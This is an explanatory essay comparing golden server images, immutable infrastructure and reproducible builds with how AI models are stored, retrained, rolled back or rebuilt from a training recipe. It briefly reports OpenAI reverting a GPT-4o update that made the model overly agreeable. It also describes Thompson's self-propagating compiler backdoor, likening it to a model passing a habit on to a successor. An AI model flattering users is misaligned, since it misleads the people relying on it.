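# Golden images and rebuilding from source as a model for AI releases

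## What is a golden image, and what is released when an AI model is released?

A golden image is a tested, stored copy of a complete computer system, from which an operator makes every running copy. Companies that run online services keep such images so that they can start a new machine in minutes and know what is on it. Many no longer repair running machines. To change anything, they change the image, start new machines from it and shut the old ones down. Developers of AI models face what looks like a similar choice. They can make the next version by training the released model further, or by going back to a copy they stored earlier and training again from there.

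### Servers, images and drift

A server is a computer that runs a program for other computers, such as the program that sends out an online shop's pages. Today it is often a virtual machine, a computer imitated in software, which an operator can create or delete with a single command. *What is a golden image?*, a guide from the Linux vendor Red Hat, defines a golden image as an "intentionally configured snapshot of a system" from which administrators deploy new copies. The image contains the operating system, the installed programs and their settings, and is also called a master image, clone image or baseline image. In a process called the build, a tool assembles the image from its source: program code, a list of software packages with their versions, scripts and settings files.

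A patch changes a machine that already exists. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines patching as "the act of applying a change to installed software" to correct a security or functional problem or to add a capability.

Suppose a shop runs three servers, all started from the same image. One of them stops taking orders because a program on it gives up after 5 seconds when the database is slow. The engineer on call fixes this by raising the limit to 30 seconds in a settings file on that server, but doesn't record the change. Two months later the server's hardware breaks, and an automatic process starts a replacement from the image, which still has the 5-second limit. At the next busy hour the replacement stops taking orders, and the engineer on call has no record of the earlier fix.

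The engineer's change is an example of configuration drift. *Phoenix Server* (2012), a short article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, uses the term for ad hoc, unrecorded changes to a system's configuration. According to *Snowflakes as code*, an article on managing servers through written code, drift used to mean inconsistencies between servers and now means a mismatch between the code and the running infrastructure. The engineer's change is drift in both senses, because the repaired server differs from the other two and from its own source.

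Some operators fight drift with software that reapplies the written specification to every server on a schedule. *Configuration Synchronization*, also on Fowler's site, says the tool's next run reverts a change made by hand. In the shop, the fix would then have disappeared much sooner. *Phoenix Server* points out that these tools correct only what the specification covers, so if it did not cover that settings file, the drift would have stayed.

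*Immutable Server* (2013) goes further and advises operators never to modify a running server. Instead, they put the longer time limit into the image, run automated tests on the changed image, and replace all three old servers with new ones. DigitalOcean's *What Is Immutable Infrastructure?* (2017), a tutorial from a cloud hosting company, adds that operators who keep older images can return to one by the same process they use to install a new one. The image leaves out the customers' orders, which are stored separately because they have to outlive the server, and the few settings specific to each server, which it reads when it starts.

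Operators call an image known-good when they have tested it and found it acceptable. It can still have faults the tests did not look for, such as the 5-second limit in the shop's image.

### How developers make a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with an input to produce an output. The weights start out random. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

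The optimizer is the rule that determines each shift. AdamW, a common optimizer, uses earlier batches as well as the latest one. Let $g_t$ be the slope of the error with respect to one weight at step $t$. For that weight, AdamW keeps two running averages, $m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t$ and $v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$, where the constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the influence of old batches fades. Apart from some small corrections, it then moves the weight in proportion to $m_t / \sqrt{v_t}$. The averages for all the weights make up most of the optimizer's state.

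A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during training, and people use the word for two different files. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the PyTorch programming library, explains that a user who only wants to run a model needs just the learned parameters. To resume training, the user must also save the optimizer's state, which often makes the file two to three times as large. (AdamW stores two averages for each weight, so the file holds three numbers per weight instead of one, which fits the upper figure.) A developer who has only the weights can still train further, but the averages restart from zero, so the training steps differ from those the original run would have taken.

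*SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026) provides the fuller kind of checkpoint for a family of language models of roughly 150 million to 3 billion weights. It includes 386 training states, saved at intervals of 40 billion tokens or less (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each state contains the weights, the optimizer's state and the run's position in the training data. A resumed run can continue from that position because the published code can regenerate the order of the documents from a seed, the starting number for a random-number generator.

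Developers usually train a model in stages. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence for a model of 16 billion weights. Pretraining, the long first stage, used 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. Mid-training used about 100 billion tokens weighted towards science and reasoning. A third stage extended the length of text the model can handle from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. These stages produced the base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Post-training turned it into the finished model in three further stages: fine-tuning on worked examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a training program reinforces those that score well. Liu and colleagues released the weights from each of the six stages.

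The stages do not always form a simple chain. For mid-training, Liu and colleagues trained several variants on different mixtures of data and combined their weights into one model. After training, Oba and colleagues computed their final model as a moving average of saved states. No single training step produced either set of weights. A training recipe is the full record needed to run the training again, so it has to include this combining and averaging as well as the data and its order, the code, settings, seeds, software and hardware.

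### What the public receives

Some developers release nearly everything. Liu and colleagues published their training code, settings and data mixtures with the weights. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models from Switzerland, lists a checkpoint for every post-training stage and fixed versions of the datasets, so that outsiders can retrace how the models were made. Liu and colleagues note that most models with downloadable weights come without their pretraining data or a complete recipe. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude don't release the weights either. They keep them on machines they control and offer access to a larger system that includes them.

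That system includes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before every conversation. It also includes filters that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and serving software that directs each request to a machine and picks words from the probabilities the model computes. All of these can change while the weights stay fixed. For programmers who call Claude from their own software, Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that each model ID stands for one snapshot, whose weights and configuration the company does not update, and that a new version gets a new ID. But the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may change, which may slightly change the model's observable behaviour. Anthropic also periodically revises the system prompt in the Claude apps, as its *System prompts* explains.

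The effect is sometimes large enough for users to notice. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning. Once a session had been idle for an hour, a bug kept deleting its earlier reasoning. And a new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. That drop was the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, 4.7, so going back to the older weights would not have fixed it. OpenAI made a similar mistake in January 2026, when it shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time and unintentionally lowered another setting as well. It restored that setting on February 4, according to its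 *Model Release Notes*.

A product name is a poor guide to what has changed. In January 2025 OpenAI moved GPT-4o's training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024 and kept the name. A new system prompt could not have done that, so the weights must have changed.

### The two vocabularies side by side

| Servers | AI models | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Golden image | Stored model | Yes. Both are files that an operator can copy exactly and test before use. |
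| Source | Training recipe | Doubtful. An engineer can read a package list and say what the server will contain. Nobody can read a model's behaviour off its recipe. |
| Build | Training run | Doubtful. A build is cheap and quick. A large training run takes weeks or months, and a second run may give different weights. |
| Patch | Further training | Doubtful. A patch changes particular files. Further training can shift every weight. |
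| Settings kept outside the image | System prompt, filters, serving software | Mostly. Both can alter behaviour while the stored file stays the same. |

Further training also differs from patching a server in how the change is made. The engineer in the shop edited a machine that was serving customers. An AI developer who trains a released model further normally works on a copy, then tests the new file before replacing the old one. In that narrow sense, a company that never alters a published snapshot already treats its models as immutable. The developer can also log every step of the further training. But like a patched server, the new model starts with everything its predecessor had acquired, including things nobody tested for.

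### Going back, or training on

Suppose testers find that the finished Instella-MoE model tends to agree with false statements. Its developers could collect examples of the behaviour they want and train the released weights further on them, which is called continued training. Alternatively, they could go back to an earlier point in the model's development, in one of three ways.

The quickest of these is a reload, in which the developers put an earlier stored model back into service without further training. OpenAI did this on April 29, 2025, when it reverted an update that had made GPT-4o overly agreeable. On June 6 it also rolled back a version of o4-mini that it had deployed less than a week earlier, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. A reload helps only if the older model doesn't have the same fault, and it loses the update's improvements.

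In a partial rebuild, the developers return to an earlier checkpoint and rerun the later stages with something changed. If the habit came from the pairs of better and worse answers, they could start from the fine-tuned model, correct the pairs and repeat the last two stages. If they suspected the mid-training data, they would have to start from the pretrained model and repeat about 100 billion tokens of mid-training and everything after it, but not the 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining.

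Oba and colleagues used the same operation as an experiment. Their models learn by recovering text from noise, and in ordinary training the noise covers the whole passage. The models had therefore never been trained on a clean opening followed by noisy text, which is the form the input takes when a model responds to a user's prompt. The researchers started a branch from each model's saved state at 1.9 trillion tokens and trained it to 2 trillion with such passages included, while the original run continued unchanged. Each pair of models shared 95% of its training. Adding the new passages removed the handicap at every model size but raised general prediction error by about 1%. Because the unchanged run served as a control, the researchers could attribute the difference to the new passages.

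A partial rebuild and continued training use the same procedure, loading stored weights and then training them, but they start from different weights. Continued training starts from the deployed model, with everything its post-training added. A partial rebuild starts from weights saved before the suspect stage, so it keeps only what came earlier.

A full rebuild runs the entire recipe again from untrained weights, so it keeps none of the faulty model's weights. It costs by far the most, and it won't fix the fault if the cause is in the recipe and nobody has corrected it, just as the shop's replacement server still had the 5-second limit.

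According to DigitalOcean, setting up a physical server could take days or weeks, so operators kept the ones they had and changed them in place. Replacing servers became practical when virtual servers made it cheap and fast. Reloading a model is also cheap and fast, but fully rebuilding a large one is not. Do operators' reasons for rebuilding servers also apply to models?

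## Why did operators replace servers instead of patching them?

Operators had reasons to rebuild servers well before rebuilding became easy. In March 1994, Steve Traugott needed to manage 300 machines at a bank, and he wrote the first version of a tool later named ISconf during a 35-minute train ride. ISconf made the same changes in the same order on every machine. Traugott hadn't planned this, but the ready-made program at the tool's core happened to work through its lists in order. He later spent far more time on monitoring and troubleshooting when he used other tools, which left the order open. Traugott and Brown (2002) tried to explain the difference in *Why Order Matters*.

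### Why the order of changes matters

Their argument starts from the fact that the program that changes a server usually runs on that server. An installation tool depends on the kernel (the core of the operating system), shared libraries (code files that many programs use), scripts and settings. These all sit on the disk that the tool is changing, so one change can affect how the tool makes the next.

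Traugott and Brown give the example of using CFEngine, a tool that manages servers, to upgrade itself. Version 2 had a new program name and accepted new instructions. If the new instructions arrive before the new program, the old program fails when running them. If the scheduled jobs that start the tool switch to the new name too early, the tool may stop running, possibly on hundreds of machines, and then it can't repair itself.

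Two changes are enough to show the general case. Suppose A and B are sets of instructions on a disk, and whichever is loaded second overwrites part of the first. Loading A and then B gives a machine that Traugott and Brown call AB, and the reverse order gives BA. The two disks differ, so the machines may behave differently, much as a model may end up with different weights if its developers swap two stages of training. Deleting B from an AB machine doesn't restore A, because B has overwritten some of A's files, so the only safe way back is a copy of the disk from before the change.

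The order of two changes doesn't matter if they are independent, meaning that they share no files and never interact. Traugott and Brown accept this, but they doubt that an administrator can know in advance that two changes are independent. Inspection and testing can find an interaction but can't rule one out. Nobody can test every order either, because $M$ changes have $M!$ possible orders. At one hour for each build and test, eight changes would take 40,320 hours, or 4.6 years, and one of Traugott and Brown's own builds had 121 steps.

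They rank the alternatives by cost:

$$C_{\text{test}} < C_{\text{partial}} < C_{\text{predict}} < C_{\text{random}}$$

"Why Order Matters" ranks the costs of testing one fixed order of changes, testing a selection of orders, predicting which changes are independent (including the cost of wrong predictions), and allowing any order. It argues that the cheapest order is the one the administrator has already tested. It therefore predicts that the cheapest way to keep two machines behaving identically is to make the same changes to both in the same order. The paper supports the ranking with argument rather than measured costs, and says that the connection between order and cost has not been proved mathematically.

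### The right packages in the wrong order

Traugott and Brown took their main practical example from *An Analysis of RPM Validation Drift* (Hart and D'Amelia, 2002), a study of software packages for Red Hat's version of Linux. A package is a bundle of files that a tool installs together. Hart and D'Amelia found five packages for the Apache web server that each put a copy of the same library, `mod_autoindex.so`, in the same place on the disk. All five copies differed. If the administrator agrees to replace the existing file, the machine ends up with the copy from whichever package was installed last.

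Suppose the packages for the programming languages Perl and PHP each install their own copy of the same library, overwriting any copy already there. An administrator installs Perl and then PHP on a test machine, which leaves PHP's copy in place, and all the tests pass. The live server already has PHP, so the administrator adds only Perl, which replaces PHP's copy with its own. Both machines now list the same packages, but the live server has a different copy of the library, and nobody has tested that combination.

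Hart and D'Amelia found that packages were surprisingly accurate in declaring which libraries they need. In Red Hat's collection of contributed packages, only 8 of 1,239 library dependencies were undeclared. The trouble came from packages that supplied different contents for the same file. Hart and D'Amelia counted 3,499 of these conflicts, although 3,095 were just between different versions of the same software. The core of Red Hat 7.2, which the company tests as a whole, had no such conflicts.

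Hart and D'Amelia thought the five copies of the Apache library probably behaved alike, but had no easy way to check. Their counts therefore show how easily an administrator can reach an untested combination, but don't measure how often such combinations fail. In Traugott and Brown's remedy, the administrator installs the packages on a test machine, records the order, and repeats it on the live machines once the tests pass, without anyone having to find the overlaps.

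### Divergence, convergence and congruence

Traugott and Brown sort all ways of managing servers into three methods and give a quick test for each.

Divergence is when running machines move away from their intended state. A shop can check for it by asking how staff make a change on live machines, how the change gets into the build for new machines, and how it reaches machines that were switched off that day. If the answers differ, the machines are probably diverging. The shop whose engineer raised a time limit by hand would fail this test, because the change reached one live server and never got into the image.

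Under convergence, a tool keeps moving running machines towards a written description, but the description covers only part of the disk. If staff can readily say how many files the tool manages, and the number is a few hundred or fewer, they are probably converging. Traugott and Brown knew of no group of diverged machines that had reached full agreement by this method alone. Nobody can say when the process is complete, because a future change may depend on a file outside the description.

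Describing a server completely is hard. Each additional item needs its own code and tests, as *Configuration Synchronization* explains, and installation tools fetch further packages that nobody listed. The list of things that should not be on a server is endless. Most teams concentrate on the 5 to 20% of a server that matters most to them, and this usually works. When it doesn't, the cause is hard to find, and the problem gets worse as the server ages.

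Congruence requires everything on a server's disk except user data and logs to match a complete description. Traugott and Brown define it by the disk's contents because a disk is finite and software can compare it bit by bit, whereas nobody can list everything a server might do. To test for congruence, they ask how staff would rebuild their oldest and most complicated machine if it were destroyed. Staff are probably using congruence if software can replay years of administrators' work in an hour, unattended, and only the user data has to be restored from backup.

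ISconf kept machines congruent without replacing them for every change. It patched running machines and kept a journal of the first image and every later change. A new machine started from the image and applied the journal's changes in order. Once these took about forty minutes to apply, the administrators built another machine this way, copied its disk and made the copy the new baseline. In their sample file, the first image dates from February 1997 and the next two from July 1998 and January 1999.

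If a congruent machine no longer matches its description, some code, procedure or security measure has failed, and staff may not know what else has changed. Traugott and Brown treat all such cases like a break-in: "correct the root cause, then rebuild." Their rebuilds took between ten minutes, for a simple workstation, and two hours, for a server in a complicated cluster that spent most of that time waiting for other machines.

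### From occasional rebuilding to constant replacement

The next step was to rebuild servers that had nothing visibly wrong with them. In *Phoenix Server* (2012), Martin Fowler imagines certifying a data centre by attacking its servers with a baseball bat, a chainsaw and a water pistol, then timing the recovery. In practice, Fowler recommends that staff destroy servers virtually at regular intervals and rebuild them. Fowler calls a server rebuilt this way a phoenix. A snowflake is a server that has become unique through drift, so that nobody can easily reproduce it. Fowler still recommends using convergent tools between rebuilds, because they are faster and less disruptive than rebuilding.

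A year later, Kief Morris dropped the patching between rebuilds. *Immutable Server* argues that updating a short-lived server while it runs gains little and adds risk each time. Morris compares leaving servers unchanged to good practice in releasing programs, where developers compile a version once, then test and deploy that same file everywhere.

Ten days after Morris's article, a different Fowler, the programmer Chad Fowler, published *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code* (2013). According to O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure*, this post gave the practice its usual name, "immutable infrastructure". The post describes how an old server goes wrong. The trouble starts as it did in the shop, with a quick edit during an outage that never gets into Chef (a convergent tool). Scheduled jobs appear that only one person understands. Eventually the staff are as afraid to change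 the server as they are to replace it.

Fowler took the remedy from functional programming, in which programs create new data instead of changing existing data. Fowler acknowledged that programmers believed in immutable data on the basis of "informal empirical evidence", and that Fowler's company had been moving its servers in the same direction for only four months.

The practice then became part of widely used container tools. A container holds one application, or part of one, with the libraries it needs, and shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. NIST (2017) announced the final version of its *Application Container Security Guide* (SP 800-190) on September 25, 2017. In a bulletin on the guide, *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) write that in most container technologies, containers are meant to be "deployed but not changed".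 Developers update a container as Morris would update a server, by replacing it with one made from a new, tested image. Automated tools make the replacement.

According to the bulletin, this approach may improve security because an organisation can deploy exactly the software and configuration it has tested. Developers also take over most of the patching from operations staff, so the two groups have to coordinate much more closely.

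Later enthusiasts read more into the 2002 paper than it contains. In a talk published by the web server company NGINX, the speaker said the paper "almost screams Docker" (a container system) and proves the value of immutability. Traugott and Brown said they offered no mathematical proof, and their own tool changed running machines every day.

### The case for repairing servers

Mark Burgess, the creator of CFEngine, compares wiping and reinstalling a faulty machine to demolishing a building to change a lightbulb. His *Testable System Administration* argues that operators do it because they have no simple way to tell what changed. A better tool would start from the result they want, whatever state the machine is in, just as a satellite navigation device finds a new route to the driver's destination if a road is closed.

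Let $s$ be any state of some setting, $d$ its desired state and $f$ the tool's repair. The repair must satisfy

$$f(s) = d \quad \text{and} \quad f(d) = d$$

so the starting state doesn't matter and running the repair again does no harm. Suppose a web server needs to support PHP and also has a module with a security hole. The administrator writes a rule that the list of modules must include PHP and must not include the faulty module. CFEngine edits that one list and leaves the rest of the file alone, whoever wrote it. If a second repair $g$ concerns a separate setting, then $f(g(s)) = g(f(s))$, and the order of the two makes no difference.

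Burgess lists "ordered sequential control" as the first myth in his slide presentation *3 Myths and 3 Challenges*, though he concedes that some complex instructions do depend on order. *Testable System Administration* goes further, conceding that the method applies only partially to real systems because packages tie separate changes together in ways that nobody can foresee. The overlapping Apache packages are an example.

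Traugott and Brown concede in turn that a tool like CFEngine can produce congruence if all machines start from a known image and all later changes are independent. They also think convergent tools are better at healing a running machine, since congruence relies on separate monitoring to detect a problem. Both sides agree that the order of changes doesn't matter when they are independent, but disagree about how often an administrator can be sure of that and how much harm a mistake does. Hart and D'Amelia's counts suggest that the risk depends on what is installed, with a distribution that one company tests as a whole being much safer than a collection of contributed packages.

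The two schools debated each other in InfoQ's *Virtual Panel on Immutable Infrastructure*, which included Burgess, Chad Fowler and Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the image-building tool Packer. Burgess and Hashimoto both ran companies that made infrastructure tools. Burgess called "immutable" a misnomer because a server receives its network address after it starts, programs on it crash, and its state depends on everything that happens to it while it runs. He had already argued in *On the theory of system administration* (2000) that a computer can match its ideal state only on average, because its users keep disturbing it.

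Hashimoto compared an image to a compiled program. A convergent tool may succeed today and fail in a few months because a library has changed, but an image already contains its libraries, so much less can go wrong when a server starts. Hashimoto did not claim that images prevent every such failure.

Burgess also objected that it is hard to see what is in a ready-made image, which he compared to a microwave dinner. An auditor checking whether a system follows the rules can read a written description of the desired state, but would have to search through the files of an image. This objection is strong against an image that someone made by hand, but weaker when the operator keeps the source, because the description then still exists. Hashimoto pointed out that both approaches use largely the same tools. For example, the operator can start a server, run Chef on it once and save the result as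 an image.

Burgess and Hashimoto also disagreed about diagnosis. Burgess feared that operators who delete a broken server would lose the evidence of what broke it. Hashimoto thought that a convergent tool was more likely to hide a fault, because it might repair the symptom on every scheduled run. A replacement server would probably show the same fault under the same conditions, so engineers could reproduce it. Operators can partly address Burgess's worry by copying the logs to another machine before deleting the server, as Morris recommends for any log worth keeping.

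### Where golden images fall short

Databases are the hardest servers to replace, because destroying one may destroy the data on it. Chad Fowler's team never made its own databases immutable. Fowler called them "cheats" and increasingly handed them to outside companies that run databases as a service.

Going back to an older image can be unsafe even when the data is kept outside the image. Suppose the shop's new software stores delivery addresses in a new format. If the new version proves faulty after a week, the operators can start servers from the previous image within minutes, but the old software may be unable to read that week's orders. Traugott and Brown give this as a reason not to rely on going back. Hashimoto says that going back has saved his company from serious problems several times, but that it requires each change to be small and the previous version to be recent.

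Images also go out of date. An image that was sound when tested still contains the same software a year later, including any security holes found since, so Red Hat's *Immutable and certified containers* tells operators to track the contents of their deployed images. Hashimoto warns that operators who are slow to replace old servers can end up running several image versions at once, with more divergence between servers than a convergent tool would have allowed.

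The source also goes out of date. Traugott and Brown repeatedly saw machines that had built correctly fail to rebuild from the same package list a few weeks later, because packages on the public servers had changed. They advise specifying the version of every package, although that alone is not enough to reproduce a disk bit for bit. Red Hat's *Convergence, Immutability, and Image-based Deployments* (2014) quotes Tomas Doran, then at the review website Yelp, as saying that "unless you regularly rebuild, you don't know that you can rebuild".

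A flaw in the image reaches every server that starts from it. Identical servers under the same load will probably all fail on the same day, while servers with different histories may not. But uniformity also makes the repair easier, since one corrected image fixes them all.

Some faults can't wait for a new image. At Fowler's company, replacing a server took longer than editing a live one, so the team allowed emergency fixes and marked each server it had fixed for replacement. Fowler called this "an ugly optimization". At the time of the panel, the team still marked servers by hand but planned to automate it. If the shop had marked its repaired server, someone would have had to put the new time limit into the image soon, while people still remembered the reason for it.

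Frequent replacement can also hide faults that develop slowly. Fowler noted that if most servers run for less than a day, certain problems almost never appear, and when one does, engineers may not think of the server's age as a cause, but added, "Maybe that's OK". Some computers can't be replaced on demand. Burgess gives the examples of computers on planes, ships and rockets, which may spend long periods offline and have to be patched where they are.

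### What made replacement cheap, and what made it right

Constant replacement needs conditions that patching does not. O'Reilly says it requires full automation, and that operators can achieve it completely only in a cloud, where software can create and configure every machine. It also needs spare capacity and automated tests, because replacing every server from an untested image spreads an untested change everywhere at once. Burgess told InfoQ that people throw things away when resources seem plentiful, and wondered whether operators would change their minds once the cloud no longer hid the cost of the waste.

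Netflix, an early user of the practice, cared about how fast new servers started because this helped it add capacity and recover from failures automatically, according to *Immutable Server*. Hardware failures left the largest services little choice. According to James Hamilton's *On Designing and Deploying Internet-Scale Services*, something fails several times a day in a service with more than 10,000 servers and 50,000 disks, so the service has to recover without waiting for an administrator, and its operators have to test the recovery often. By May 2013, *Immutable servers* (2012), an entry in the software consultancy Thoughtworks' guide to new technology, reported that the example of cloud providers was changing what companies expected of their own data centres.

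The reasons for rebuilding predate these conditions and don't depend on them. Staff don't know what is on a server that many people have patched over several years. A test on one machine is weak evidence about another unless the two are the same. A team that has never rebuilt a server can't be confident that it could rebuild one after a fire. Traugott and Brown gave all of these reasons in 2002, for physical machines.

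Most of the evidence that replacing servers is worthwhile comes from experience. Thoughtworks' *Moving to Phoenix Server Pattern* describes a team that doubted it could recreate its live servers, which all differed from one another. The team took several months to switch while also working on other projects. A later article in the series, *Moving using Phoenix Pattern Part 3*, lists faster recovery from incidents as one aim of the new setup.

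The most specific figure comes from Traugott and Brown, who calculated that automation would pay for itself five months after its introduction in an organisation with 300 diverging machines and 2% growth a month. For most organisations, they put the figure at under eight months. They used a model with typical values as inputs and say that it agrees with the organisations they had converted, but Traugott was a consultant who sold such conversions. In an article produced with a company called Luminal, O'Reilly promises simpler operations and fewer failures but gives no measurements. Neither source compares failure rates on servers that operators patched with those on servers they replaced.

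The convergent school has the same weakness. Burgess wrote in 2000 that system administration rested mainly on "anecdotal experiences", and later cited the millions of computers running CFEngine as a sign that its approach worked. Such wide use shows that many operators found the tool useful, but not that their servers failed less often than they would have if operators had replaced them instead of patching them.

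The argument for replacing servers rests on reasoning about machines whose state is unknown, supported by practitioners' reports, and it is stronger when rebuilds are quick. When a rebuild takes minutes, an operator can do one for every change. Traugott and Brown, whose rebuilds took up to two hours, made routine changes to live machines in a recorded and tested order, periodically saved a new baseline image, and rebuilt a machine when it departed from its description and they could no longer be sure what was on it.

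## What does rebuilding from source prove that a stored image cannot?

When one of Traugott and Brown's machines no longer matched its description, they rebuilt it from a stored image and a journal of later changes. This works only if the image is sound. Suppose an intruder broke into the shop's build machine a year ago and put a program in the golden image to steal customers' passwords. Every server started from that image would match it exactly and would also run the intruder's program.

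The shop can confirm that its copies are faithful by comparing hashes, which are short strings that a program computes from files. Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash, and for modern hash functions nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. But a matching hash shows only that the copy equals the image, not that the image came from the source that the shop's engineers wrote and reviewed.

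To check that, someone has to rebuild the image from its source and compare the results. Most container images would fail this check. *It's Not Just Timestamps*, a study by Oreofe Solarin, examined 2,000 code repositories that each contained a Dockerfile, the written instructions for building a container image (summarised in Reproducible Builds, 2026). Of these repositories, 56% produced an image, and only 2.7% of those gave identical bits when rebuilt. Changing the settings of the build infrastructure raised that share to 21.3%.

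### How independent parties check a build

According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if any party can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the specified outputs from the same source code, build environment and instructions. The developer or distributor declares which outputs must match and which parts of the environment matter. The outputs may be programs, packages or whole disk images, but usually not build logs. The environment usually includes the build's settings and the versions of all the software it uses.

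Debian, a free operating system that volunteers assemble from tens of thousands of packages, shows how a check works:

1. Debian's build machine turns a package's source into the files that users install. It also produces a `.buildinfo` file, which records the environment it used.
2. An outsider downloads the source and the `.buildinfo` file, installs the listed software versions on another machine, and builds the package there.
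3. The outsider computes the hash of the new package and compares it with the hash of the one Debian distributes.

If the hashes match, an intruder could have altered the package during the build only by altering both builds in the same way. This becomes harder with every additional party who repeats the check. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* explains that several parties can thus agree on the correct result and treat any deviation as suspect. If four outsiders get the same hash and Debian's package has a different one, Debian's build machine needs investigating.

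*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes an automatic monitor that checks every new release. It rebuilds the packages whose source has changed and raises an alarm if any hash differs.

Outsiders have to rebuild the package that users receive. A developer can build a package twice on test machines and compare the results, but this shows only that the package can be reproduced. It can't reveal that someone has compromised the official build machines, as Holger Levsen explained in a talk reported by Reproducible Builds (2026).

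### What makes two builds differ

Most differences between builds have mundane causes. heise's *Debian 14* lists timestamps, random build IDs and file order, and GNU's *Reproducible Builds* adds the names of the user and the build directory. WordDisk's *Reproducible build* describes several common fixes.

| Cause | What happens | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build writes the current time into its output | Supply a fixed date, remove the date afterwards, or run the build with a fake clock |
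| File order | The build packs files in whatever order the disk returns them | Sort the files first |
| Build path | The compiler records the directory it ran in | Use a directory with the same name, or replace the name with a fixed one |
| Random IDs | A tool generates a new identifier on each run | Fix the random seed, or use a tool that does not add one |
| Downloads | The build fetches a file that later changes | Store the file and record its hash |

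A user on the project's mailing list ran into the last of these with grep, a program for searching text. Arch Linux's checking service listed grep as reproducible, but the user's rebuild differed because the build downloaded translations that had since changed. The user suggested that such services keep rebuilding packages that have already passed.

The differences in the table don't usually affect what the program does, but somebody has to investigate each one to establish that it is harmless, and GNU warns that this can take real work. Identical bits make that investigation unnecessary.

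Some researchers accept a weaker standard than an exact match. In *No Snake Oil*, which Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises, Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases of Python packages. Two automatic rebuilding tools reproduced 15.4% and 19.1% of packages exactly. The researchers then wrote rules for ignoring differences that don't matter, and could show that 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source were equivalent to the published packages. Anyone who relies on this result has to trust the rules as well as the rebuild.

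### Debian makes it a requirement

Debian began enforcing reproducibility on May 9, 2026. *Bits from the release team* announced that Debian's software now keeps a new package out of "testing", the collection that becomes the next stable release, if the package can't be reproduced. It also blocks an update if the package was reproducible before and no longer is.

Debian could require packages to be reproducible because almost all of them already were. It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* reports that 98.29% of the packages that run on any type of processor were reproducible at the time (23,731 passed and 414 failed). Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* gives a rate of over 98% for every processor type.

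These figures come from rebuilding the packages that Debian distributes, in the recorded environment. Reproducible Builds also runs a stress test that builds each package in deliberately different environments, and 95.4% of the packages for ordinary PCs gave identical results. Gevers (2026), who wrote the announcement for the release team, acknowledged in a follow-up that some people call the first test easy, but argued that it checks what users care about, which is whether anyone can reproduce the files they install.

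Gevers also said the team would allow exceptions. Levsen (2026), in *bits from the release team (Debian)*, welcomed the decision but expected it to take "a few more years" before all 42,000 source packages in a release are reproducible on all eight processor types.

### A compiler that changes its successors

The declared environment includes a compiler, the program that translates source code into a file the computer can run. If everyone who checks a package uses the same compromised compiler, they will all get the same compromised package, and their hashes will match.

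*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a Turing Award lecture, explains why inspecting the compiler's source and compiling it again can fail as a defence. The C compiler is itself written in C, so developers use each version to compile the next.

Thompson began with a harmless example. C programmers write `\n` for a new line, and Thompson wanted to add `\v` for a vertical tab. The compiler needed the character's number, 11, so Thompson put it in the compiler's source, compiled it and installed the result. The new compiler accepted `\v`, so Thompson could replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. After that, the number no longer appeared in the source, but each compiler still passed it on to the next, much as an AI model might pass on a habit to a successor it helps to train.

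The attack works in the same way. Thompson changed the compiler to recognise the source of the Unix login program and add a second password, which he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes again. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. Anyone who then used the installed compiler to compile the clean source would get another compromised compiler.

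### Wheeler's test

The attack depends on the defender having only one line of compilers. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) adds a second line as a check, developing an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998.

Let $A$ be the executable of the suspect compiler, $s$ its published source, and $T$ a compiler from elsewhere that can also translate $s$. Let $c(s, X)$ be the executable that compiler $X$ produces from $s$. In the simplest case, the developers say that they made $A$ by compiling $s$ with a compiler built from the same source. The test then has four steps:

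1. Compile $s$ with $A$ and confirm that the result is identical to $A$.
2. Compile $s$ with $T$, which gives a new compiler, $B = c(s, T)$.
3. Compile $s$ again with $B$, which gives $c(s, B)$.
4. Compare this result with $A$, bit for bit.

If the source and the executable correspond, then

$$c(s, c(s, T)) = A$$

$A$ and $B$ will normally contain different bits, because different compilers translate the same source differently. But both should be working versions of the program $s$ describes, so they should produce the same output from the same input. When the input is $s$, $A$ produces $A$, so $B$ should produce $A$ too. If $A$ contains hidden code that isn't in $s$, $B$ won't have it, because $T$ made $B$ from $s$ alone. So $B$ will produce a clean compiler that doesn't match $A$.

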